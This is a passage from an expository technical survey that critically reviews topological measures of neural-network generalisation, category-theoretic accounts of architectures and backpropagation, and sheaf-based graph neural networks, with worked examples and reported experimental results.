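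The variance worked about as well as neural persistence for deciding when to stop training, so the stopping rule doesn't need the topology. Using the variance took far less computation, stopped training one to two epochs later on average, and gained at most 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. Girrbach and colleagues could not reproduce the original stopping results, even with the original code and advice from its authors. They suspect that the trained networks differed. In their own runs, though, stopping on neural persistence gave slightly higher accuracy than stopping on validation loss, so the rule is usable.

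Their repair, deep graph persistence, standardises the weights in each layer, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that variance no longer dominates. It also replaces the average over layers with a single matrix. For each pair of a network input and a network output, it finds the path whose weakest weight is as large as possible and enters that weight in the matrix. It then applies the spanning-tree formula to this matrix.

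The new measure no longer tracks the variance, but it was no better for early stopping. It did better at detecting corrupted images, once Girrbach and colleagues multiplied each weight by the activation passing through it. With batches of 100 CIFAR-10 images, it detected added Gaussian noise 51 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent for the best competing method. A non-topological method did better on blurred CIFAR-10 images, and the topological method was also weaker on rotation and zoom.

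In an ablation on the MNIST handwritten digits, an earlier method that averages neural persistence over layers detected the noise 37 per cent of the time. Standardisation alone raised this to 75 per cent, whole-network paths alone to 68 per cent, and both together to 79 per cent. So the paths do carry information, but standardisation, an elementary statistical step, gave most of the improvement on its own.

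### The dimension of a training run

Training moves a network with a million weights along a path through a space of a million dimensions. In 2020 Umut Şimşekli and others proposed that generalisation depends on the path's fractal dimension, which can be far smaller than a million. A smooth curve has dimension 1, but a path that is jagged at every scale, like a rough coastline, can have a higher one. *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Birdal, Lou and colleagues, 2021) shows how to calculate this dimension from the bars of persistent homology.

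Their method picks n points on the path and joins them by the tree with the shortest total length, whose edges correspond to the bars for components. It then repeats the process for larger n. On a line segment, extra points never make the tree longer than the segment. In a filled square, neighbouring points are about 1/√n apart when the n points are evenly spread, so the tree's length grows like √n. In d dimensions the length grows like $n^{(d-1)/d}$. If a plot of log length against log n has slope m, the estimated dimension is d = 1/(1 − m). Formally, the persistent homology dimension is the smallest exponent α for which the sum of the edge lengths, each raised to the power α, stays below one fixed limit for every finite set of points.

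Birdal and colleagues prove that, for large enough n and with probability at least 1 − γ,

$$\sup_{w \in W} |\hat R(w) - R(w)| \le 2B\sqrt{\frac{(\dim_{PH} W + 1)\log^2(nL^2)}{n} + \frac{\log(7M/\gamma)}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of training examples, W is the set of all weight settings on the path, $\hat R$ is the average loss on the training data and R is the expected loss on new data. The left side is the largest generalisation gap at any point of the run. The path must stay in a bounded region, and the loss must lie between 0 and B and change at most L times as fast as the weights. The constant M limits how strongly the path may depend on the training data. An event about the path and an event about the data may be at most M times as likely to occur together as they would be if the path and the data were independent.

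The bound depends heavily on the last assumption. With 50,000 examples, dimension 2, B = L = M = 1 and γ = 0.05, the right side is about 0.17, which would be informative. But training makes the weights depend on the data, which can make M large. Once log M reaches a quarter of the number of examples, the right side exceeds B whatever the dimension, and the bound is uninformative. Nobody knows how to measure M for a real training run.

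Birdal and colleagues tested two convolutional networks (AlexNet and a smaller one) and fully connected networks with five and seven layers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They varied the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each training step, and estimated the dimension from the last 200 or 1,000 steps. A lower dimension went with higher test accuracy and a smaller gap. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, Kendall's rank correlation between dimension and gap was 0.93, 0.36 and 0.73 at three batch sizes, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Adding the dimension to the loss as a penalty raised the test accuracy of a small convolutional network, mostly at learning rates where ordinary training went badly. However, they compared this with training without any penalty, so a simpler penalty might have worked as well.

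### Learning rates and bad starts

At a fixed batch size, networks in such an experiment differ mainly in learning rate, which affects both the shape of the path and how well the network generalises. The shape and generalisation could therefore be correlated even if neither influences the other.

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, investigated this possibility by repeating experiments from a 2023 follow-up by Benjamin Dupuis and others, with six learning rates and six batch sizes. The follow-up had added a second version of the dimension that avoids the constant L. It measures the distance between two weight settings by how much their losses differ on the training examples. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with the generalisation gap, which runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order).

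| Network and data | Dimension, ordinary distance | Dimension, loss-based distance | Norm of the weights | Learning rate ÷ batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

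The original correlation mostly held, with one failure for the loss-based version. But the norm of the final weights, which measures their overall size, tracked the generalisation gap more closely in every row of the table. On images, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which is known before training begins, also tracked the gap more closely. The norm does not explain generalisation either, because its correlation with the gap changes sign between the house-price and image data.

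Tan and colleagues computed partial correlations to remove the influence of the learning rate. At each batch size they regressed both the dimension and the gap on the learning rate, then correlated what was left over. They judged significance with a permutation test, comparing each result with those from randomly reordered data. With the ordinary distance, no significant correlation remained in about two thirds of the 24 combinations of network and batch size. The loss-based version kept a significant correlation in 17, and Tan and colleagues suggest that it may be the better measure. However, seven of those 17, all on house prices, were negative, so a higher dimension went with a smaller gap, contrary to what the theory would lead one to expect.

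They also used a test based on conditional mutual information to check whether the dimension carries any information about the gap among networks with the same learning rate and batch size. They found no significant dependence in 20 of 24 cases on MNIST, but significant dependence in 20 of 24 on house prices. The MNIST result is weaker than it looks, because a test on 60 networks can easily miss a modest relationship.

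Tan and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by changing the starting point of training. They first trained networks on randomly labelled images until the networks had memorised the labels, then trained them on the correct labels. Such a network fits its training data as well as any other but generalises worse. Learning rate and batch size stayed the same, so they could not produce a spurious match between dimension and generalisation. For a five-layer network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the badly started networks had the lower dimension despite their larger generalisation gap. For AlexNet, both versions of the dimension ranked the networks correctly. Tan and colleagues found no pattern that a user could use to predict which result to expect.

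The ordinary dimension also failed to track the generalisation gap as a convolutional network got wider. The network's test accuracy rose, dipped and rose again, a known effect called double descent. The dimension showed double descent too, while the gap moved steadily in one direction.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which gives only an upper limit on the gap. If that limit is loose, the gap can vary in any way beneath it. Tan and colleagues suspect that real training may violate the theorem's assumptions, or that the dependence between data and path has a larger effect than the dimension.

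### Newer bounds

Later theory has concentrated on these two weaknesses. A real training run visits finitely many points, and a finite set has fractal dimension zero, so strictly speaking the dimension has no role in the 2021 bound for such a run. *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the dimension with the sum of powers of edge lengths that Birdal and colleagues had used to estimate it. The new bound still contains a mutual-information term for the dependence between data and path, which has the same role as log M.

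Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, removed that term. In its place they put a stability parameter $\beta_n$, roughly the amount by which losses along the run can change when one training example is replaced. Leaving out constants, the expected worst gap is at most

$$\beta_n^{1/3}\left(1 + \mathbb{E}\sqrt{\log C(W)}\right)$$

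where C(W) is a topological measure of the path, such as the sum of edge lengths. One can estimate both quantities, and Tuci and colleagues found that $\beta_n$ falls as the training set grows.

Guarantees for $\beta_n$ are harder to obtain. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses, the worst-case bound is of order T²/n after T steps. With 5,000 steps and 50,000 examples, T²/n is 500, far too large to be useful. The result for non-convex losses requires a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/k at step k, but Tan and colleagues used constant rates.

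In *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) call the information terms essentially intractable for commonly used optimisers and describe stability as the only known way to avoid them. Şimşekli and Dupuis, who helped develop these bounds, supervised the survey, which makes the admission of intractability notable but means that the endorsement of stability is not independent. The main results of *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) still include a mutual-information term. The new bounds have a sounder basis than the old one, but they do not address the finding about learning rates, which concerns the evidence that a lower dimension means better generalisation.

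### Dimension in language models

Rieck's group has since turned from weights to activations, measuring their intrinsic dimension to detect wasted training and memorisation in language models. This dimension is a local property of the activations, not a property of the path of training. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours if the nearby data lie along a line, and quadruples it if they fill a plane.

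The obvious baseline for the dimension is the loss on held-out examples, which practitioners already plot during training. On tasks such as classification, the dimension has one practical advantage over this loss, because it needs only unlabelled text. The experience with neural persistence suggests two other sensible baselines, the variance of the vectors and the number of principal components that account for most of it. Both take little compute and also need no labels.

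### When a correlation is enough

On a grid of learning rates and batch sizes, any quantity that responds to the learning rate is likely to track the generalisation gap. A larger grid only makes the correlation more statistically significant, so testing more networks of the same kind would not have exposed the problem with persistent homology dimension. The experiments with shuffling and bad initialisations were informative because they deliberately broke such links. Neither required new mathematics, and the original teams could have run both.

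How much a confounded correlation matters depends on its use. A stopping rule needs only a signal that levels off at the right time in networks similar to those already studied, and both neural persistence and the variance can provide one. A penalty in the loss acts on the measure directly, so it needs a causal link between the measure and the gap. If the dimension and the gap fall together only because both respond to the learning rate, lowering the dimension at a fixed learning rate may not reduce the gap.

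## Category theory as a language for architectures and training

Most categorical work describes how the parts of a network and the steps of its training fit together. Unlike the topological measures of generalisation, it does not assign a trained network a number that can be tested, so an experiment can seldom contradict it. The evidence for its value has to come from what people can build or check with it.

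### Categories, functors and monads

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C compose to give an arrow from A to C. In a longer chain, it makes no difference which pair is composed first. Every object also has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. Sets and functions form a category, and so do network layers. Each object is then the set of lists of a given length, and a layer that turns three numbers into four composes with one that turns four into two. A category can also have a single object, such as the set of two-pixel pictures, with one arrow that leaves each picture alone and one that swaps its pixels. Two swaps compose to the identity.

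A functor F from one category to another preserves composition, meaning that F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f), and sends identities to identities. The list functor, for example, sends the set of numbers to the set of lists of numbers, and sends a function to the operation that applies it to every entry. Because functors preserve composition, doubling every entry and then adding one to every entry gives the same list as a single pass that does both. Some compilers rely on this law to merge two loops into one.

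A monad is a functor from a category to itself with two extra operations. One wraps a plain value, and the other merges two layers of wrapping into one. For lists, wrapping turns 3 into [3], and merging turns [[1, 2], [3]] into [1, 2, 3]. An algebra for a monad is a rule for evaluating wrapped values that agrees with both operations. Addition is an algebra for the list monad because the total of 1, 2 and 3 is the same whether or not one adds up the inner lists first. Averaging isn't, because it doesn't agree with merging. The average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, but averaging the inner lists first gives 1.5 and 3, whose average is 2.25.

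### Backpropagation as a chain of two-way maps

Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for computing the gradient of the loss. It runs the network forwards, then works back from the output and obtains the derivatives for each layer from those of the layer after it. Categorical accounts package the two directions together as a lens, which is a pair of functions

$$f: A \to B, \qquad f': A \times B' \to A'$$

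The forward map f turns an input into an output. The backward map f′ takes the original input and a signal that arrives from the next step, and returns a signal for the previous step. If a second lens (g, g′) follows, the composite works like this:

$$a \mapsto g(f(a)), \qquad (a, c') \mapsto f'\big(a,\; g'(f(a), c')\big)$$

The function 3x² + 1 is a chain of three lenses. At x = 2, values move down the table in the forward pass, and signals move up it in the backward pass, starting with 1 at the output.

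| Step | Value in | Value out | Backward map | Signal in | Signal out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 | 4 | (x, s) ↦ 2xs | 3 | 12 |
| Multiply by 3 | 4 | 12 | (x, s) ↦ 3s | 1 | 3 |
| Add 1 | 12 | 13 | (x, s) ↦ s | 1 | 1 |

The output is 13 and the derivative is 12, which agrees with the formula 6x. (The 12 among the forward values is a coincidence.)

Crescenzi (2024), in *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning*, traces this line of work to a 2019 paper by Brendan Fong, David Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras. Their building block, the learner, has a set of parameters and three functions: one computes an output, one updates the parameters using the correct answer, and one computes a "request", an adjusted input meant to bring the output closer to the correct answer. Suppose a learner multiplies its input by a weight of 0.5. Given an input of 2, it outputs 1, but the correct answer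 is 2. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.7 and the request is 2.5. In a chain of learners, the request is used as the correct answer for the previous learner.

Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras showed that gradient descent defines a functor from parametrised functions to learners. Updating a whole network at once therefore gives the same result as updating each part separately using information passed between the parts. The theorem requires an error function whose derivative determines the correct answer, which rules out the absolute error because its derivative is always 1 or −1.

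In 2022 Geoffrey Cruttwell and others replaced learners with lenses with parameters. These pass back derivatives rather than requests, so they do not need the restriction on the error function. The loss, the learning rate and the optimiser each become a separate lens that a programmer can swap. The team wrote a Python library based on this design and used it to train a handwritten-digit classifier. Crescenzi reports accuracy comparable to that of models built with ordinary tools. This is the expected result if the library works, since both kinds of software calculate the same gradients.

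### Beyond the chain rule

Describing 3x² + 1 as a lens adds nothing to the chain rule. Let R send each smooth function to the lens whose backward map multiplies the signal by the function's derivatives. The theorem that R is a functor, R(g∘f) = R(g)∘R(f), is the chain rule with a record of where to evaluate each derivative.

However, the definition of a lens does not require the backward map to be a derivative. Rounding a number to the nearest integer has derivative zero almost everywhere, so ordinary backpropagation through a rounding step gives earlier layers no signal to learn from. Engineers get round this with the straight-through estimator, which rounds on the forward pass and returns the signal unchanged on the backward pass. These two maps form a lens, which composes with other lenses. *Programming Backpropagation with Reverse Handlers for Arrows* (2026) builds such custom rules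 into its account of how a network's layers determine the whole backward pass. Crescenzi also describes work by Paul Wilson and Fabio Zanasi on training Boolean circuits, in which every value is 0 or 1. Here the abstract definition guides the choice of what replaces the derivative. This extends gradient-based learning to new objects, although Crescenzi gives no accuracy figures for it.

Lenses also fit ordinary software imperfectly. The backward map of the composite contains f(a), so it has to compute this value again. Engineers sometimes do this to save memory, a technique called gradient checkpointing, but they usually store the value instead. According to Crescenzi, lenses cannot describe the usual practice. Gavranović (2024), in *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning*, developed a more general structure, weighted optics, partly to remove such limits, but Crescenzi lists as a conjecture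 that it covers this case.

Zanasi, who worked on the 2022 lens paper, supervised Crescenzi's thesis. Even so, Crescenzi concedes that the theory "does not offer explicit insight with respect to architecture design".

### Constraints and implementations

Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024), a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind and the company Symbolica, want one mathematical language for two ways of describing network architectures. In their position paper, *Position*, they observe that some people start from a constraint, such as the rule that shifting a photograph should shift the output in the same way, and solve for the layers that obey it. Others write a sequence of operations in software such as PyTorch, which computes the gradients automatically. With the first approach, there may be no practical way to solve for the layers, and with the second, it is hard to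 tell from the code whether a constraint holds.

They begin with symmetry. Take the monad that pairs a picture x with a symmetry operation g still waiting to be carried out. Merging combines two waiting operations into one, and an algebra carries the operation out. A map f between two such algebras respects their structure if it makes no difference whether the operation comes before or after it:

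$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

This is equivariance, the condition behind convolutional networks. For a picture of two pixels, a linear layer has four weights:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (a x_1 + b x_2,\; c x_1 + d x_2)$$

Swapping the pixels first gives $(a x_2 + b x_1,\; c x_2 + d x_1)$, while swapping the outputs gives $(c x_1 + d x_2,\; a x_1 + b x_2)$. These results agree for every picture only if a = d and b = c, so two weights remain. On a longer row of pixels that wraps round at the ends, the same calculation produces a convolutional layer. Gavranović and colleagues acknowledge that this result is well known in signal processing.

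Their next step goes beyond symmetry, because symmetries are always reversible and many computations are not. A list is either empty or a first entry h followed by another list t. An algebra for this structure (now without a monad's extra operations) consists of a starting value $r_0$ and a step $r_1$, and together they determine exactly one function on lists:

$$f(\text{empty}) = r_0, \qquad f(h, t) = r_1(h, f(t))$$

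With 0 as the starting value and addition as the step, f sends [3, 5, 2] to 3 + (5 + (2 + 0)) = 10. Programmers call such a function a fold. To get a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one entry at a time and updates an internal state, replace the step by a small network, or cell, with weights p:

$$f_p([a, b, c]) = \mathrm{cell}_p(a, \mathrm{cell}_p(b, \mathrm{cell}_p(c, s_0)))$$

The same parameter p appears at every step, and Gavranović and colleagues prove that this weight sharing follows from the algebra. Their setting has a second level of arrows, which change a function's parameters. In this setting, the parameter space of a suitable algebra always comes with a way to copy a parameter and a way to discard one. The same construction turns binary trees into recursive networks, which combine the results from two branches. It also turns Mealy machines (automata that map a state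 and an input to an output and a new state) into recurrent networks that produce an output at each step.

Recurrent networks and weight sharing are much older than this derivation, and the paper credits the link with folds to a 2015 essay by Christopher Olah that uses the language of functional programming. The paper's new contribution is a single construction that covers both symmetric layers and recurrent networks, including their nonlinear parts. It reports no experiments and offers no new architecture that outperforms an old one. Gavranović and colleagues hypothesise that the framework could lead to networks that learn only well-typed programs or verifiably correct arguments. They leave the general correspondence between a single cell and its fully unrolled network as a conjecture.

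Another example in the paper shows how much such a specification leaves open. A linear recurrent network that outputs an endless stream of numbers has only two weights, $w_o$ for the output and $w_n$ for the next state, and each output is $w_n$ times the previous one. Over 100 steps the output is multiplied by $w_n^{100}$, which is about 0.00003 for $w_n = 0.9$ and about 13,800 for $w_n = 1.1$. Gradients shrink or grow in the same way, which made recurrent networks hard to train. Crescenzi notes that the categorical accounts do not address this problem.

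In his thesis, Gavranović compares deep learning to alchemy and says that "There is no periodic table of neural network architectures." The thesis calls its framework prescriptive, meaning that programmers can implement it directly. The periodic table did more than that, because Mendeleev used its gaps to predict the properties of missing elements that chemists later found.

### A new architecture from an old algorithm

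The closest equivalent in Crescenzi's survey is a 2022 study by Andrew Dudzik and Petar Veličković, who also worked on the position paper. They started from the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest routes through a network of roads. It repeatedly updates the best known distance $d_u$ to each town u:

$$d_u \leftarrow \min\Big(d_u,\; \min_{v}\,(d_v + w_{vu})\Big)$$

where v runs over the neighbouring towns and $w_{vu}$ is the length of the road from v to u. Each update gathers distances, adds road lengths and keeps the minimum. A graph neural network, in which neighbouring nodes exchange messages, has similar stages: it gathers vectors, combines them with a small network and adds up the results. Dudzik and Veličković described both with the same kind of diagram, whose arrows specify which data go where.

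Changing the arrows in the diagram gives a different network. Dudzik and Veličković used the formalism to design messages that also take intermediate nodes into account, and these improved the average score on CLRS, a benchmark on which networks learn to imitate textbook algorithms. Crescenzi doesn't give the size of the gain or the details of the comparison, though. Messages that involve a third node take more computation, so the baseline should have extra computation too. The diagram also leaves out the small network that combines the vectors.

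A 2024 follow-up derived a design rule from similar algebra. In many algorithms only a few nodes change at each step, so it would be useful if a node could handle messages as they arrive and still end up in the same state. One condition for this is

$$\varphi(s,\, m \oplus n) = \varphi(\varphi(s, m),\, n)$$

where s is the node's state, φ the update, m and n two messages and ⊕ the way of combining them. Taking the maximum satisfies it, but an update that averages the state with the message does not. Engineers can apply this rule without any category theory, and Crescenzi admits that much of the follow-up falls outside the subject.

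### Diagrams as blueprints and as penalties

In a string diagram, wires stand for data and boxes for functions, and strict rules determine which drawings describe the same computation. Ordinary pictures of networks in research papers often omit details that a programmer needs. Crescenzi surveys string diagrams that are precise enough to implement, and *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (2026) also aims to formalise and implement the algebra of networks. FunctorFlow, a software library, compiles a categorical diagram into a trainable language model. Its "left Kan extension" compiles to ordinary attention, so any gain is in how people write the model.

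Another group of methods trains networks using a diagram in which two routes should give the same result. The loss penalises any difference between them, as in the fibre-bundle network from The Gradient. The best-known example is CycleGAN, published in 2017, which learns to turn photographs of horses into zebras and back, with a penalty if the round trip changes the picture. In 2019 Gavranović described a network of this kind as a functor out of the diagram. Replacing the horses and zebras with faces wearing glasses on one side, and separate faces and glasses on the other, produced a network that could remove or insert glasses. Crescenzi calls this approach functor learning. The training procedure is the usual one, and the categorical part is the observation that the same diagram and penalties can define a different task when the data change. Crescenzi describes no comparison with another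 method.

In another example from the survey, the network learned to translate names of chemical elements from English into Chinese by matching the pattern of bonds between elements in the two languages. The structural penalty alone did not determine a unique translation, so training also used some known pairs of names.

Sridhar Mahadevan of Adobe Research has made diagram penalties part of a much larger programme. His AAAI paper *Rethinking AI* (2026) proposes categories and functors as a new foundation for all of artificial intelligence, and his ICML tutorial *Unifying Attention and Diffusion with Kan Extension Transformers* (July 2026) presents the methods. One of them, diagrammatic backpropagation, adds up the squared differences between routes over every triangle and square in a diagram and minimises the total by gradient descent. *Learning in Infinitesimal Non-Compositional Sketches*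 (2026) treats ordinary losses as a special case, since a prediction and its correct answer are also two routes that should agree, but a description that fits every loss does not help in choosing one.

The tutorial's experimental evidence for diagrammatic backpropagation is a student project on 4×4 Sudoku. The project reports an eightfold speed-up over a baseline Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The diagram encodes the rule that no digit may repeat in a row, column or block. A Transformer with a plain penalty for repeated digits would be a fairer baseline, since it would have the same information.

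### Kan extensions in language models

The programme's main controlled experiment concerns Kan extensions, which extend a functor from one category to another in the lowest or the highest consistent way. For example, if a post office lists prices only for whole kilograms, and prices may not fall as weight rises, the lowest consistent price for a 1.5 kg parcel is the 1 kg price (the left Kan extension) and the highest is the 2 kg price (the right Kan extension).

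*Kan Extension Transformers* (Mahadevan, 2026) interprets attention as a left Kan extension, because each word position in a Transformer collects a weighted sum of vectors from other positions. Its new network, KET, also collects vectors from pairs of neighbouring positions. A position can draw on pairs throughout the text in the quadratic version, but only on pairs that include it in the restricted version. Mahadevan says the term "Kan extension" is exact only in special cases and is otherwise an interpretation.

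The test used two-layer networks on three collections of text. Each model predicted the next word using only the words before it. The table gives perplexity, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

| Model | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 124.47 | 163.92 | 232.52 |
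| Geometric Transformer | 127.17 | 157.74 | 215.69 |
| KET, quadratic | 133.37 | 156.42 | 210.30 |
| KET, restricted | 137.19 | 161.12 | 213.76 |

The quadratic KET was 7 per cent worse than the Transformer on the first collection and 5 and 10 per cent better on the others. The Geometric Transformer, which mixes neighbouring positions with a simpler local operation, achieved about four fifths of that gain on WikiText-2 and three quarters on WikiText-103. So most of the benefit probably comes from giving the network direct access to neighbouring words, which an ordinary convolution also does. The quadratic KET also adds a second attention step, but the table includes no Transformer with a second ordinary attention step to compare it with.

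Deeper but narrower networks, with 8 or 16 layers, had to predict four words at once. The restricted version of KET beat the Transformer in four of six comparisons and lost in two, with perplexities differing by at most 2.4 per cent. The two designs performed practically the same when the networks had to repair a corrupted copy of the four words.

Scores improved much more when positions could also exchange their own predictions. The quadratic KET's score fell from 133.37 to 31.43 on Penn Treebank, and a Geometric Transformer reached 1.05, which is almost perfect. But a prediction made at a later position depends on the words before it, including the word that an earlier position must predict. Mahadevan states that these figures do not measure ordinary language modelling, and attributes the largest gains to the additional information rather than to the architecture. In *Analysis of the Geometric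 Transformer*, Mahadevan acknowledges that an earlier lecture had compared a network that could see later words with a Transformer that could not.

### The order of adapters and edits

Two other experiments in the ICML tutorial use the Lie bracket AB − BA, which measures how much the order of two operations matters. The bracket comes from geometry and algebra, although Mahadevan places it in a categorical framework.

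The first concerns adapters, small additions that adjust a trained language model to a subject or style. Mahadevan penalised the brackets between adapters so that the order of applying them would matter less. With the penalty, the brackets were smaller than without it by a factor of 113 on WikiText-2 and 118 on WikiText-103, while the loss was less than 0.01 higher. The effect of order on the model's output scores shrank much less, by factors of 3.4 and 3.9. The obvious control is a penalty on adapter size, because halving two adapters divides their bracket by four.

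The second experiment, called LASKO, searches for useful pairs of edits to the written instructions of an AI agent. With 160 possible edits, it found all the useful pairs in 168 trials, while an exhaustive search needed 25,441 and 168 random trials scored 0.009 out of 1. Mahadevan had designed this benchmark so that the benefit depended on making edits in the right order. On a less artificial task, repairing a model of causal claims about coffee, LASKO reached a perfect score in 19 trials and an exhaustive search did so in 73, while 19 random trials scored 0.645. When eight different language models ran the trials, LASKO saved time with all of them, but its scores ranged from 0 to 1. The method selects pairs partly by comparing which fields each edit reads and writes. A programmer could do that with a plain list of dependencies, but the tutorial does not include this baseline.

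### The comparison with types

A sceptic can accept every theorem above and still call most of them restatements, because gradient descent, convolution, recurrent networks and attention all predate their categorical descriptions. Defenders can answer that a precise language becomes useful later, as types did in programming. A type records what kind of value a variable holds, so a type checker can reject, before the program runs, an attempt to divide a name by a date. Types do not improve a program that is already correct, but they catch mistakes, even for programmers who have never studied type theory.

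The best case for such a payoff in software is automatic differentiation. In 2018 Conal Elliott derived a library in the programming language Haskell from the requirement that differentiation should respect composition. Most libraries keep a changeable record of the computation, but Elliott's doesn't need one. Crescenzi considers such records hard to run in parallel, but reports no measurement of what Elliott's design gains. Gavranović and colleagues point to JAX, a widely used library that treats networks as pure functions and can therefore automatically transform them and check the shapes of their data. JAX shows that a disciplined language helps people who build networks, but most of the benefit comes from functional programming, which engineers can use without knowing category theory.

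Unification has produced one tested result, the messages through intermediate nodes. More often it explains what is already known. Researchers knew from experience of four weaknesses in convolutional and message-passing networks. One is that some networks confuse images made of the same parts in different arrangements. *A Functorial Formulation of Neighborhood Aggregating Deep Learning* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces all four to a common source, the failure of local pieces of information to fit together uniquely.

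Verification would be the most valuable payoff, but Gavranović and colleagues only express hope for it and give no example. A network that can output only well-typed programs could still produce one that does the wrong thing. Mahadevan's book on the subject comes with computer-checked proofs of its theorems, but these don't verify the behaviour of any trained network. A more modest demonstration of value would be a categorical checker that finds mistakes in real training code that existing tools miss, such as weights shared in the wrong place.

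## Sheaves and graph neural networks

Most sheaf designs are graph neural networks, which process graph data such as molecules, linked web pages or payments between people. Each node has a vector of numerical features, and each layer updates this vector using those of neighbouring nodes. Unlike most categorical work, sheaf designs have scores on public datasets, so one can compare them directly with simpler networks.

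### The sheaf Laplacian

A cellular sheaf on a graph assigns a vector space, called a stalk, to each node and edge, and a linear restriction map from each node's stalk to the stalk of every edge that touches the node. In categorical terms, it is a functor from the graph's nodes and edges to vector spaces. Borgi, Severino and colleagues (2026), in *Sheaf-MPNN*, explain the definition with an analogy from the study of opinions. A node's vector is its private opinion, and each restriction map determines how the node expresses that opinion in the conversation along one edge. Two neighbours agree if their expressed opinions match, even when their private ones differ.

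The sheaf Laplacian L adds up the disagreement at each node v:

$$(Lx)_v = \sum_{e=\{u,v\}} F_{v,e}^{\top}\,\big(F_{v,e}\,x_v - F_{u,e}\,x_u\big)$$

Here $x_v$ is the node's vector and $F_{v,e}$ is the restriction map from v to the edge e. Its transpose carries the difference between the mapped vectors back from the edge to the node. Sheaf diffusion repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of Lx from x until the mapped vectors from the two ends of every edge match. If the maps are such that only zero vectors can match on every edge, all the vectors shrink to zero.

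The smallest example has two nodes, u and v, which hold the numbers 3 and 1, and one edge. If both restriction maps are 1, the edge compares 3 with 1 and L is the ordinary graph Laplacian. If the map at v is −1, the edge compares 3 with −1. The two Laplacians are

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L_{\text{sheaf}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

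Subtracting half of Lx gives the next node values. In the ordinary case, Lx is (2, −2), so the nodes move to 2 and 2. In the sheaf case, Lx is (4, 4), so they move to 1 and −1. Repeating the step changes neither pair. Ordinary diffusion makes the nodes agree, while diffusion with this sheaf gives them opposite values.

None of this needs a sheaf, because an edge with weight −1 gives the same matrix, provided the diagonal sums the absolute values of the weights. Designers of graph networks were already using negative weights, and *Neural Sheaf Diffusion* (Bodnar, Di Giovanni and colleagues, 2022) offers its theory partly as an explanation of why they help.

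Larger stalks can help separate classes. In a triangle whose three nodes belong to different classes, giving every edge the weight −1 means that neighbouring nodes must have opposite values. If the first node is positive, the second must be negative and the third positive, but the third must also be opposite in sign to the first. Only zero values satisfy all three edges, so diffusion erases the features. With two-dimensional stalks, each edge can instead represent a rotation by 120 degrees. Three such rotations make a full turn, so the constraints are consistent and the nodes' features settle in three different directions.

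### What the separation theorem proves

A layer of the graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard design, is one step of ordinary diffusion with a weight matrix and an activation function added. Repeated diffusion averages features over neighbouring nodes until, in a deep network, they can become too uniform to be useful, a problem called oversmoothing. Averaging also works badly on heterophilic graphs, where edges tend to join nodes of different classes. Fraudsters, for example, mostly make payments to honest people, so averaging over neighbours makes a fraudster's features resemble an honest person's.

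Bodnar and colleagues asked which classes a linear classifier can tell apart after diffusion has run for ever. They proved the following for connected graphs:

- With one-dimensional stalks and positive weights, diffusion cannot separate two equally large classes if every edge joins one class to the other.
- If negative maps are allowed, some sheaf separates any two classes from almost any starting features.
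- With three or more classes, no choice of one-dimensional maps is enough. Every node's features end up as a multiple of the same vector, so all the nodes lie on one line, and a single cut cannot isolate a class in the middle.
- Diagonal maps can separate C classes if the stalks have at least C dimensions. Orthogonal maps (rotations and reflections) can separate four classes with two dimensions and eight with four.

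They summarise the result as showing that any node-classification task reduces to diffusion with the right sheaf. However, the two-class proof uses the correct labels to set the sheaf's signs, making a node's map negative if the node belongs to the first class and positive if it belongs to the second. The theorem therefore guarantees that a suitable sheaf exists, but this is of little use for training a network that has not yet learned the labels. *A Bochner Weitzenböck Decomposition for Cellular Sheaf Laplacians* (2026) similarly observes that the theory as a whole covers what sheaf networks can represent, but not which sheaves they learn through training.

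The infinite-time limit is also far from practice. Bodnar and colleagues acknowledge that GCNs with few layers can do well on heterophilic graphs, and do not think this contradicts their theorem.

### Learning the maps

The first sheaf network, which Jakob Hansen and Thomas Gebhart published in 2020, used a sheaf built by hand for an artificial problem. Neural Sheaf Diffusion learns the sheaf from data. At each layer, a small network reads the features of the two nodes on an edge and outputs the restriction maps, which can be diagonal, orthogonal or unconstrained matrices. The layer then performs one step of diffusion:

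$$X_{t+1} = X_t - \varphi\big(\Delta_t\,(I \otimes W_1)\,X_t\,W_2\big)$$

The matrix $X_t$ holds the features of all nodes, and $\Delta_t$ is the sheaf Laplacian at layer t, normalised so that nodes with many edges do not dominate. $W_1$ mixes the entries within each stalk, $W_2$ mixes the feature channels, and φ is the activation function.

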